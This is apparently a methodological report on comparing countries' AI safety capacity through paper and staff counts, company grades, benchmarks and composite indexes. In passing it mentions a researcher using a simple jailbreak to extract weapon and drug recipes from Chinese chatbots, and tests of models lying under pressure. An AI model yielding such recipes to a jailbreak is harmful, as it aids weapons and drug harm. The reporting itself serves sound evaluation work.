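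A headcount can include or exclude fellows. If 2,000 to 2,500 people each work full-time for three months, they do 500 to 625 person-years of work, about as much as McAleese's entire technical field does in a year. Many fellowships are part-time, so the true figure is lower. Fellows should have their own row. Otherwise, a country that hosts a large summer programme will seem to have gained a large research workforce.

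MATS publishes the best-known evidence on what people do after a training programme. In a post for MATS while it was raising money, Ryan Kidd reported 446 alumni over three and a half years. Of those who took part before 2025, 80% work on AI safety and 10% have founded safety organisations or teams, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The 446 also includes people who took part in 2025, so multiplying it by 80% wouldn't give a reliable count of alumni working on AI safety.

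The percentage may be too high as well. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) warns that its survey of alumni outcomes is opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. Kidd doesn't say whether his figure rests on that survey. If it rests on a similar one, the overestimate could be large. Suppose that 150 of 300 alumni reply and 120 of those, or 80%, work on safety. If only half of the alumni who didn't reply work on safety, the true share is 65%. MATS is also among the most prestigious programmes, so its rate is probably not a reliable guide to the others.

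The field has more trouble finding people who can supervise the newcomers. The hiring review found that organisations without enough experienced staff accept only juniors who can already work alone, and that research managers are among the hardest people to recruit. In *It’s still up to us in 2027*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez also says that many safety organisations can't grow because they can't find the right people. She is urging readers to change careers, so she has reason to stress the shortage, but the review draws on several hiring managers and reaches much the same conclusion.

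A headcount doesn't show how many researchers can supervise others. Suppose country X has 100 safety researchers, 10 of them experienced enough to lead others, and country Y has 80, 25 of them that experienced. If each leader can supervise three people, X has good supervision for only 30 of its 90 juniors, while Y can supervise all 55 of its juniors and take on 20 more. Y is therefore much better placed to grow, despite having fewer researchers. MATS now has about 100 mentors for each group of about 120 fellows. The mentors also have other jobs, and MATS (2026) has moved from two fellowships a year to three, so its growth depends on how much time senior researchers can spare.

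### A better count

As with institutions, a country comparison of people should start from the work, not from a list of known safety groups.

The analyst takes the hand-checked safety papers from the last two years and lists every author with their current workplace. One co-authored paper is weak evidence that somebody works on safety, so the analyst should estimate what share of each person's research is on safety. The simplest way is to divide their safety papers by all their papers. A researcher with three safety papers out of ten counts as 0.3 of a full-time equivalent (FTE). This ignores time spent on teaching and management, but does so consistently across countries.

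**Staff who don't publish.** The next group to count is the technical staff of national institutes, the safety teams of AI companies and the people at independent evaluators. Most of their names are on team pages and in the contributor lists of system cards. The search needs a Chinese speaker to go through university laboratories' own pages. For companies that won't disclose their numbers, the table should give a range, such as 40 to 119 for Anthropic, and the definition used for each end.

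Someone with a university post and a place on a company's safety team will appear twice unless duplicates are removed. Matching by name alone can lower China's count, because many Chinese researchers have identical names in the Roman alphabet and would be merged. It would also count a person twice if they sometimes publish under an initial. Comparing workplaces and co-authors as well as names catches most errors of both kinds.

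The overlap between the two lists helps to estimate how many people both lists miss. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking a sample, releasing it, and counting how many fish in a second sample carry the mark. If one list has *a* people, the other has *b*, and *m* people are on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. The figures below are invented.

| | Country X | Country Y |
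|---|---|---|
| Authors of safety papers | 300 | 250 |
| People on staff pages | 200 | 40 |
| People on both lists | 100 | 20 |
| Different people found | 400 | 270 |
| Estimated total | 600 | 500 |
| Margin of error | 530–670 | 350–650 |

Half of the people on each country's staff pages also appear as authors, so the author lists probably contain about half of each workforce. Country X has 48% more people than the other country among those found, but only 20% more in the estimated total, and the margins of error overlap, so the estimates are too uncertain to rank the two. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. People who publish are probably also more likely to have a public staff page, which makes the estimate too low. Company staff who appear on neither list are the largest group it would miss.

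Three grades of seniority are enough: fellows and students, researchers who work independently, and people who lead a group or supervise others. Years in the field are a poor guide to seniority because much safety research dates from 2024 or later and many good supervisors came from other areas of machine learning. Leading a group or repeatedly being the senior author of students' papers is better evidence.

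The analyst assigns each person's FTE to the country where they work, using the same rules as for paper credit, and lists the country of their first degree in a separate column. Before publishing, the analyst should ask about 30 people in each country how much of their time they spend on safety. This is a small survey, but none of the published headcounts is based on one. If Chinese professors spend twice the share of their time on safety that their papers suggest, and Americans don't, the FTE figures need correcting by country.

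## Using measures built specifically for safety work

Counts of papers, patents and people come from general sources that an analyst has to filter for safety work. A few organisations have built measures specifically for safety. They read papers by hand, grade companies, test models, or publish enough about those tests for an analyst to trace whose tools developers use.

### Databases that people build by hand

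*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), from Concordia AI, uses a database that its staff compiled by reading papers. They collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, and included only those that studied large models or AI models for scientific research. They included work on attacks that break a model's safeguards and on misuse for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, but excluded work on lethal autonomous weapons and on the security of model weights and data. They acknowledged that the restriction to frontier models excludes many safety papers on smaller ones.

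The database lists about 130 papers for the period, averaging six a month for seven months and then nearly 15 a month for the last six. Alignment was the most common topic, and few papers were about interpretability.

To identify research groups, the staff took the last two or three people listed on each paper, who usually guided the work, and called them anchor authors. They counted a group as "key" if one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities.

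The number of key groups depends heavily on that threshold. Concordia AI's October 2023 list had 13 groups. For the 2024 edition it raised the threshold, removed five groups, merged two and added four, so the number of groups fell while monthly output more than doubled. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) lists 24 groups as of mid-December 2024, although output had risen only to 18 papers a month. Concordia AI suggests that more researchers are making safety their main focus. The longer period may also explain part of the increase, if the December list draws on the whole database, which by then covered 20 months instead of 13. A researcher who anchors one paper every six months has two after 13 months and three after 20, and so becomes "key" while working at the same pace.

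Concordia AI released a 2026 edition in July, with an interactive website. Its list of groups can be compared directly with the earlier ones only if the threshold and the period are the same.

The hand-built count of eighteen papers a month comes to about 216 a year, while ETO's broad classifier implies roughly 2,100 Chinese safety articles for 2024, about ten times as many. The hand-built count is better evidence about work on the most advanced models, and ETO's about the wider field.

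Concordia AI's database covers only China, so it can't rank countries. A matching database for the United States or Britain would need several things:

- **A rule for "substantial" contribution.** One option is that at least half the authors, or one anchor author, must work in the country. Concordia AI's 11 groups include Microsoft Research Asia, which has an American owner, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers were based in the United States. An American database could claim both.
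- **The same restriction to frontier models.** This would cost some countries more than others. Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference tracker, and much of it uses small models, so a country that specialises in it would lose many papers.
- **The same kinds of publication.** Concordia AI collects preprints and papers. An American database on those terms would miss the research that Anthropic and OpenAI publish only on their websites.
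- **A definition of a group that fits both countries.** ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety work in China has almost no funding, partly because Chinese charity law puts philanthropy under Communist Party leadership. Much American safety research comes from non-profits and companies, and on a company paper with 40 authors the last three names may not have guided the work.

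Compilers also know their own country best, so each team would probably find a larger share of its own country's papers. Each team could search for the other country's papers too, and the overlap between the two lists would show how many each had missed, by the same arithmetic as for lists of people.

### Grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains they knew. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. It converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

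| Company | Score | Owner's country | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | United States | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | United States | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | United States | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | United States | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | China | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | China | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | United States | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | China | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | France | No |

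When companies are grouped by their owner's country, the average American score is 1.78, the Chinese 0.74 and the French 0.33. Counting Google DeepMind as British again puts Britain first, with 2.01, and lowers the American average to 1.73. The American lead over China has grown from 0.83 to 1.04 since the December 2025 edition, mostly because DeepSeek's score more than halved. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions, so some of the change may come from the grading.

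Averages also hide the spread within each country. xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. In December, The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, although Z.ai had outscored Meta.

The domains show where the American lead comes from. The averages below convert the published letter grades back into points, so they are approximate.

| Domain | United States (5 companies) | China (3 companies) |
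|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 |

The two countries are nearly level on current harms, the domain that covers test scores and known incidents. The gap is wide in the domains where reviewers rely mostly on what companies publish about themselves. American companies may well have better practices, but the index can't separate better practices from more publishing.

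The four companies that didn't answer the survey scored 0.58 on average, while the five that answered scored 1.83. Two of the three Chinese companies didn't answer, compared with one of the five American ones. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it also lets a company earn credit for unpublished practices. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, could use it to share details of their whistleblowing policies.

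Silence probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. For China to match the American average, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek would have to average 2.24, almost OpenAI's score, and nobody has evidence that their undisclosed practices are that good. Z.ai did answer, and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud. It reported that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Silence may lower a company's score, but companies with weak practices also have less reason to reply.

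Some of the index's indicators suit some countries better than others. The index gives credit for joining voluntary schemes, including the G7's reporting framework, the EU's code of practice and the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, but it lists no Chinese schemes. According to Concordia AI, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. Reviewers did allow a little credit for signed commitments under safety frameworks.

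The indicator for outside testing before release has a similar problem. Reviewers saw no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. But according to Concordia AI, Chinese law requires developers to register public chatbots and let regulators check the models before release, although the checks concentrate on matters such as political content and discrimination. Developers had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them take these checks into account.

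Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the index's panellists share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. One panellist, Yi Zeng, also leads the group behind the *Global Index for AI Safety*, so the two sources are not fully independent. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so no one can check whether reviewers favour companies from their own country.

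The index also covers only three Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis studied how often nine Chinese developers, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, publish safety results. It examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch.

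SemiAnalysis gave no American figure, so 3.6% can't show that China is behind. It also warned against ranking companies by their percentages, according to عرب 48's Arabic-language news report *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Companies name and divide their releases differently, and SemiAnalysis did not count a result for one size of a model toward its other sizes. A company that tests its main model and releases it in 20 sizes would therefore have a disclosure rate of 5%, while one that releases only the tested version would have 100%. A fair comparison would count each family of models once and apply the same rule to American developers.

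Disclosure is also not always the company's choice. Colville describes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* how Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws its model GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

### Testing models and grouping them by country

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what companies disclose, because outsiders can run them on any public model. Concordia AI does this on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers the platform's first edition, found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. Scores for several Chinese families, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, spiked early and then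 declined in some areas. Concordia AI focuses on China, so it has little obvious reason to favour American companies.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. In the first edition, the highest scores had risen by 17% to 50% over a year. The new version could account for some of the later rise, so, as with ETO's data, comparisons are reliable only within one edition.

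Shanghai AI Lab's tests raise the same difficulty. Its 2025 report covered seven kinds of risk, while *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses five.

Four other sets of tests show how much a country comparison depends on the choice of test. The Future of Life Institute collected the results for its reviewers in May 2026. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful answers, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy and fairness as well as safety. The dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, includes tests of lying under pressure and of attacks on AI agents. The averages below cover four American-owned models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3), three Chinese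 ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6 Max) and Mistral Large 3.

| Tests | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| CAIS dashboard (lower is better) | 45.5 | 57.0 | 69.3 |

The United States leads on two of the four, China leads narrowly on one, and TrustLLM is a tie. Even these small gaps depend on how the compilers handled gaps and errors in the data:

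- Gemini has a score of zero on HELM Safety's bias test, and its average leaves that test out. Including the zero would cut the American average to 0.88, almost level with China. Random guessing on the test scores about a third, so the zero is probably a failed run, and leaving it out is reasonable.
- Gemini's published AIR-Bench average, 0.77, is lower than its score in each of the four risk categories, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Using the mean of the categories raises the American average to 0.85, still just behind China.
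- Qwen has no result for the CAIS test of attacks on agents, in which the other two Chinese models did badly. Giving Qwen their average would worsen China's score from 57.0 to 58.5.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, while the American companies and Alibaba keep theirs private. On HELM Safety, the five closed models average 0.93 and the three open ones 0.76, a gap three times as large as the one between the United States and China. Alibaba's Qwen, a closed Chinese model, has the highest score of the eight. This sample is too small to tell whether openness or nationality matters more, but a table by country should at least show which models are open.

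Scores for open models may also overstate their safety. As UK AISI notes, anyone can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are public, so a test of the original version measures only how the model behaves before someone alters it.

**Safety scores that measure ability.** In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into a single score for general ability. They then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks, and found that many of the benchmarks followed general ability closely. On such a benchmark, a country with more capable models tends to get a higher "safety" score even if its developers did no extra safety work.

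Suppose a model's expected safety score is 40 plus half its ability score. Country X's model scores 80 on ability and 78 on safety, and country Y's scores 60 and 74. X leads on safety by four points, but its expected score is 80 and Y's is 70, so X is two points below expectation and Y is four above. These adjusted figures are better evidence of safety work, though the raw scores are better evidence of how safe users will find each model.

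The CAIS dashboard tries to avoid the problem by using benchmarks that correlate little with general ability, according to the Future of Life Institute. The United States has its clearest lead on these benchmarks, which suggests that the lead isn't only a by-product of more capable models. The lead comes mainly from tests of resistance to attacks on agents, refusal of dangerous virology questions, and how well models' confidence matches their accuracy. Chinese models did slightly better on the test of lying under pressure, averaging 29 to the American models' 32, where lower is better.

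A newer problem is that the best models score near the maximum on some of the tests, and a test that every leading model passes can no longer distinguish between countries. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic has started looking for new measures. Three of the eight models scored a perfect 1.00 on one part of HELM Safety.

Single demonstrations are weaker evidence than any of these tests. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* disputes the idea that China leads. The project's staff used a simple jailbreak, which they say OpenAI blocked long ago, to get weapon and drug recipes from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots. They also cite DeepSeek's own papers, which report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The reported rates are more informative than the demonstration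 because they measure how often jailbreaks succeed and show DeepSeek well behind Alibaba, another Chinese company.

### Tracing whose tests developers use

A system card can show that a developer used a piece of work to decide whether a model was safe to release, whereas a citation shows that another researcher mentioned it. Researchers can compare countries by listing the outside testers, benchmarks and tools in each card and assigning each one to a country.

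The example below uses the Future of Life Institute's summary of the outside testers of three 2026 models. Apollo Research began in London, Irregular began in Israel, and SecureBio and Dreadnode are American.

| Model | Outside testers | United Kingdom | United States | Israel | Country not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, the American centre, Irregular | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
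| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Britain leads with four of the nine mentions of outside testers. If each model's testers share one credit, Britain has 1.73 and the United States 0.73, because UK AISI was Claude's only outside tester and so received that model's full credit. Britain's total comes entirely from UK AISI and Apollo Research, and without Apollo the United States would lead the simple count.

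Tracing benchmarks to their makers gives a different answer, with the United States ahead. All three developers used virology questions from SecureBio. Anthropic also used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench from Stanford and CyberGym from Berkeley. OpenAI used CVE-Bench, from the University of Illinois. Google DeepMind used LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from the non-profit FutureHouse, and RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills. All six benchmarks are American, so Britain matters more as a tester of these models and the United States as a source of the tests.

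No Chinese tester or benchmark appears in either list. This is some evidence that China has limited influence on American developers, but little evidence about influence within China, where companies publish few comparable documents. Influence in the other direction is easier to find. Z.ai reports its GLM-5 model's score on CyberGym, and Microsoft Research Asia has worked on improving Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. An analyst could extend the search to Chinese technical reports, registration rules and national standards, which probably cite more Chinese work.

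Mentions also differ in importance. Google DeepMind cited Gemini's RE-Bench results as a reason for judging the model to be below its warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic ran a set of AI research tasks on Claude but based its decision on other evidence. A three-point scale would capture this difference by giving one point if the card only names the test, two if it reports a result, and three if the developer relied on the result in a decision about risk.

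Developers control what goes into the cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what its system cards include, and that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. The count may therefore miss much of what state bodies do. OpenAI also offers to pay its outside testers, so a country whose testers sell their services could gain mentions through good marketing. UK AISI, the American centre and METR have no financial ties to OpenAI.

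The method misses influence through law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and the EU's code of practice asks for outside evaluation. The EU may therefore have shaped these documents considerably even if they include no European benchmarks.

### Asking experts

The Future of Life Institute surveys a small panel of experts, who grade companies rather than countries. Experts who compare countries often do so in opinion articles. The China Media Project piece was a reply to an article in *Nature* that argued China leads the world in AI governance. Both sides chose their own evidence, and neither claim is about research or testing capacity as a whole.

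A survey should avoid asking experts which country leads, because people tend to know their own country's work best. Suppose 70 American and 30 Chinese experts each name the most useful safety work of the past year, and 80% of each group name something from their own country while the rest name something from the other. The United States gets 62 votes and China 38, even though both groups favored their own country at the same rate. Giving each national group equal weight produces a tie. The survey should also include experts from third countries, whose answers may be less affected by home bias, and ask every expert to name specific papers, tests or tools. The analyst can then assign each one to a country and check whether the experts who named it had used it.

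## Combining indicators into a ranking

Paper counts, staff numbers, company grades and test results come in different units and often rank different countries first. A composite index rescales, weights and adds them to give each country one score. Each step involves a choice that can change the order of the countries, and the final ranking alone doesn't show those choices.

### Building an index step by step

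The analyst first chooses indicators, ideally ones that measure different things, because two that measure the same thing give it double weight. The next step puts them on a common scale. Min–max rescaling, the simplest method, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100 and places the others in proportion:

score = 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

When each indicator is scaled from 0 to 100 between the group's lowest and highest values, adding one very large country can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the lowest values are zero and the highest are 1,000 papers and 100 testers. Country X has 1,000 papers and 20 testers, so it scores 100 and 20, an average of 60. Country Y has 500 papers and 60 testers, so it scores 50 and 60, an average of 55. If the analyst then adds a country with 10,000 papers and few testers, X's average falls to 15 and Y's to 32.5, which puts Y ahead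 although neither country has changed. Taking logarithms of the paper counts before scaling would have put Y ahead both times.

Other indexes score countries by their distance from the average. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates how 40 countries govern AI. It gives an average country 50 points and adds or subtracts 25 for each standard deviation above or below the mean. Scores are cut off at 0 and 100, so every country more than two standard deviations above the mean gets 100.

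The remaining steps are easier to follow with two countries whose indicators are already on a 0–100 scale.

| | Research | Evaluation | Talent | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 20 | 70 | 60.0 | 50.1 |
| Country B | 55 | 60 | 55 | 56.7 | 56.6 |

A ranks first by the ordinary average. B ranks first by the geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) because it penalises a weak area. Ten more points on evaluation would raise A's geometric mean by 7.3, while ten more on research would raise it by 1.8. Either increase would raise A's ordinary average by 3.3.

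The choice of mean depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A country that can't test a new model doesn't gain that ability by publishing more papers. This favors the geometric mean if the index is meant to measure readiness. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so countries with no recorded activity in an area need a minimum score above zero.

The weights matter as much. If research and talent are weighted equally, A leads on the ordinary average until evaluation's weight exceeds about 38%. Equal weights give evaluation 33%, so raising its weight by five or six percentage points reverses the order. No calculation can settle what the weights should be. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford's general ranking of national AI activity, acknowledges that its default weights are a judgement and invites users to change them.

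Missing data can distort a ranking. Suppose A doesn't publish its evaluation figures. A formula in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) divides each country's total by the number of indicators available for it, so missing indicators are ignored. Zeng and colleagues extend last year's figure by the average growth across countries or, if last year's figure is also missing, use the average of the country's related scores. If A has no earlier figure, both rules give it a score of 80, so A gains 20 points by withholding its lowest score. Entering a zero instead would give A 53.3 and put B ahead. An analyst can safely conclude only that A leads if its true evaluation score is above 10.

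### Inside the *Global Index for AI Safety*

The *Global Index for AI Safety* is the best-known composite that explicitly ranks countries on AI safety. Its overall score combines six pillars. The February 2025 edition gave the United States 76.0, the United Kingdom 74.6, China 72.7 and South Korea 70.3, while Saudi Arabia came eleventh with 43.9.

| Pillar | Contents | Bearing on safety research |
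|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | A general cybersecurity score; a count of AI incidents | None directly |
| National institutions | Whether the country has a listed institute, network or laboratory | Shows that a body exists, whatever its size |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | Slight |
| Research status | Safety papers and patents | Direct for papers, almost none for patents |
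| International participation | Signatures and attendance at ten events or initiatives | Shows that someone from the country took part |
| Existential safety preemption | Government plans (60%); company grades (40%) | None |

The cybersecurity score comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and covers a country's general defences, so it would be much the same if nobody there worked on AI. The incident count comes from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, and more incidents lower a country's score. The monitor recorded 366 incidents in 2022 and 7,979 in 2024, probably largely because the press became more interested in AI. Heavy AI use and wide press coverage make a country look worse, however good its safety research is.

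Most of the laws in the third pillar are not about AI safety either. China's entry is its Cybersecurity Law, Saudi Arabia's is its Anti-Cyber Crime Law, and the American entry is a 2015 Senate bill on sharing information about cyber threats. Zeng's group acknowledges that few laws specifically target AI safety. The summary and the appendix are also inconsistent. The summary lists New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand. The appendix lists both for Singapore, which the summary leaves out.

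A country can earn credit in three pillars from a single institute. Britain's AI Security Institute counts as a national institution, its testing software Inspect as a technical framework, and its attendance at the first meeting of the institutes' network as international participation. Japan also gets credit in all three pillars through its institute. This partly explains why countries with institutes hold most of the top places in the ranking.

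The fifth pillar counts ten activities. Four are declarations from government summits on AI safety and military AI, and three are meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists, many of them Chinese or Western. The others are the network meeting, a set of company commitments, and a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk that people signed as individuals. The United States has all ten, Britain and Canada nine, and China seven. A country is credited with the public statement if at least one person from it signed. Twenty-nine countries, including Switzerland and Chile, have this credit, so it is almost no guide to how much research a country does.

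Every government scored zero on the sixth pillar because the group found none with a strategy for existential risk. The pillar therefore depends entirely on the grades the Future of Life Institute gave six companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategies. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D−, while Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) each got an F.

Google DeepMind's D grade counts for Britain. If the pillars have equal weight and the group converted the grade in proportion to an A+, the company adds about 1.6 points to Britain's total, most of the country's 1.9-point lead over China. Yet Britain has no tick for the company commitments in the fifth pillar, although Google DeepMind signed them with its parent, so the group apparently counted the company as American there.

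Newer grades would change little. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. France now has a graded company, Mistral, but its F counts as zero, the same as having no graded company.

Argentina's rank shows how much the total score can differ from research output. It ranks thirteenth with 27.9 points, ahead of Italy and India, which have about 800 safety papers each. It has no listed law or framework and took part in none of the ten international activities, but Zeng's group lists its cybercrime unit as an AI safety institution. If one listed body earns full marks and the pillars count equally, the unit adds 16.7 points, and Argentina would rank last of the 40 without it.

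South Korea has 653 safety papers and ranks fourth in the Global Index for AI Safety, while Germany has 1,816 and ranks ninth. An index of government preparedness could reasonably put South Korea ahead, since it has a national institute and Germany doesn't. But readers could take the name to mean that the index covers more than government preparedness.

Zeng's group wants countries to recognise their own deficiencies and learn from each other, and says it does not aim to sort them into models and laggards. The pillar scores suit that purpose because a ministry can use them to see where its country is weak. The overall score, which is the part newspapers print, doesn't show this.

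### What other national indexes say about safety

Four other indexes often appear in discussions of safety leadership, and safety is a small part of each.

Stanford's Vibrancy Tool combines 42 indicators in eight categories, one of which is responsible AI. AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete* gives the United States 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59 in the 2025 release. Much of the American lead comes from investment, infrastructure and general research, so a country could score very well overall while doing little safety work.

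The AGILE Index comes from the same Chinese group as the *Global Index for AI Safety*, and its 2025 edition has 43 indicators in four pillars. One indicator covers papers on AI safety and security, combining a country's total with their share of its AI papers. Because Zeng and colleagues average at every level, an indicator's weight depends on how many indicators are in its dimension and how many dimensions are in its pillar. Safety papers are one of three indicators in their dimension, and that dimension is one of five in its pillar, so their weight is 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1.7% of the total. The incident count is the only indicator in its dimension, which is one of two in its pillar, so its weight is 12.5%. AI incidents therefore have more than seven times the weight of safety research, a difference that the list of indicators doesn't show.

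The Global Index on Responsible AI covers government policy, so it is useful for comparing commitments but contains little information on research or testing capacity. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* summarizes the second edition, published in 2026. Safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of governance, but much of the new policy deals with technical safeguards and does too little about human harms. In the Global South, 78% of responsible AI frameworks are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. Southern frameworks grew faster in percentage terms, from an average of 2.5 topics to 4.7, but northern ones grew from 8.2 to 11.1, so the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

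Fudan University in Shanghai published the newest of the four, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, in July 2026. It gives the United States 77.5 and China 71.4, against an average of 39.3 across 40 economies. It weights capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability equally. None of its 37 indicators measures safety research or model testing. The closest are in a group called "trustworthy", in which China ranks first. That group combines an incident count, a measure of governance tools, and a score for government maturity that the centre took from another index.

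Indexes often reuse scores from other sources. The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses the Future of Life Institute's grades, and both it and the AGILE Index use the UN cybersecurity score. Two indexes may therefore agree about a country partly because they include the same scores.

### Whether rankings favour their makers' countries

If compilers simply put their own country first, the published results would show it. They mostly don't.

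| Index | Made in | First place | Maker's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2024 | China | United States | 2nd |
| *Global Index for AI Safety*, 2025 | China | United States | 3rd |
| AGILE Index 2025 | China | China | 1st |
| Global AI Innovation Index 2026 | China | United States | 2nd |
| Fudan governance index 2026 | China | United States | 2nd |
| Vibrancy Tool 2025 | United States | United States | 1st |
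| AI and Democratic Values Index 2025 | United States | Five countries share the lead group | Outside the lead group |
| IMD digital and AI ranking 2026 | Switzerland | United States | 9th |

A Chinese state institute publishes the AI innovation index and has ranked the United States first in all seven editions (刘 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Washington-based Center for AI and Digital Policy, puts Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. The Swiss business school IMD ranked the United States first, China seventh and Switzerland ninth, according to VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh*.

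The scores are more suggestive than the ranks. The United States scores between 76 and 79 in four of these indexes, while China scores 72.7 in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, 71.4 in the Fudan index, 60.5 in the innovation index and 37.0 in Stanford's. The last two make the fairer comparison because both measure general AI strength with about 40 indicators, whereas the first two concern governance. China trails by 18 points in the Chinese-made innovation index and by 42 in Stanford's.

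Favouritism by either side could explain that gap, but it also has innocent explanations. Rescaling alone can raise a runner-up's score a lot. In the earlier example, a country with a tenth of the leader's papers scores 10 on a plain scale and 75 after taking logarithms. The Fudan centre takes logarithms of many of its indicators, which helps every country that is far behind the leader.

A ranking also depends on which subjects its compiler chooses to measure. The full Fudan report in Chinese, 全球人工智能创新治理中心's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), presents its framework as closely matching the ideas on global AI governance that China promotes. The index gives inclusiveness the same weight as capability. Inclusiveness covers the supply of open-weight models, models' language coverage, and finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. China ranks first on it, with 75.1 to America's 60.4. The centre's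 director may well be right that these things matter. An American compiler who gives weight to private investment also makes a defensible choice that suits the home country.

The AGILE Index 2025 is the case most worth checking, because China overtook the United States between editions. Zeng and colleagues attribute America's fall mainly to its more lenient approach to AI legislation, citing the repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A country gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for one in preparation, so the repeal would lower the US score on that indicator by 50 points. But the indicator has a weight of about 1.2%, so this would lower the overall US score by only about 0.6 points. That is less than the US lead in the first edition, when the United States scored just above 70 and China 68.5, according to *China emerges as leader in AI development and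 governance*, a reprint from China Daily. The method notes still use the United States as an example of a country that scores 100.

Something else must have contributed to the swap. The 2025 edition added 26 countries and several indicators, and adding countries can change the other countries' rescaled scores. Recalculating the 2024 results for the original 14 countries under the 2025 rules would separate real changes from the effects of the new method.

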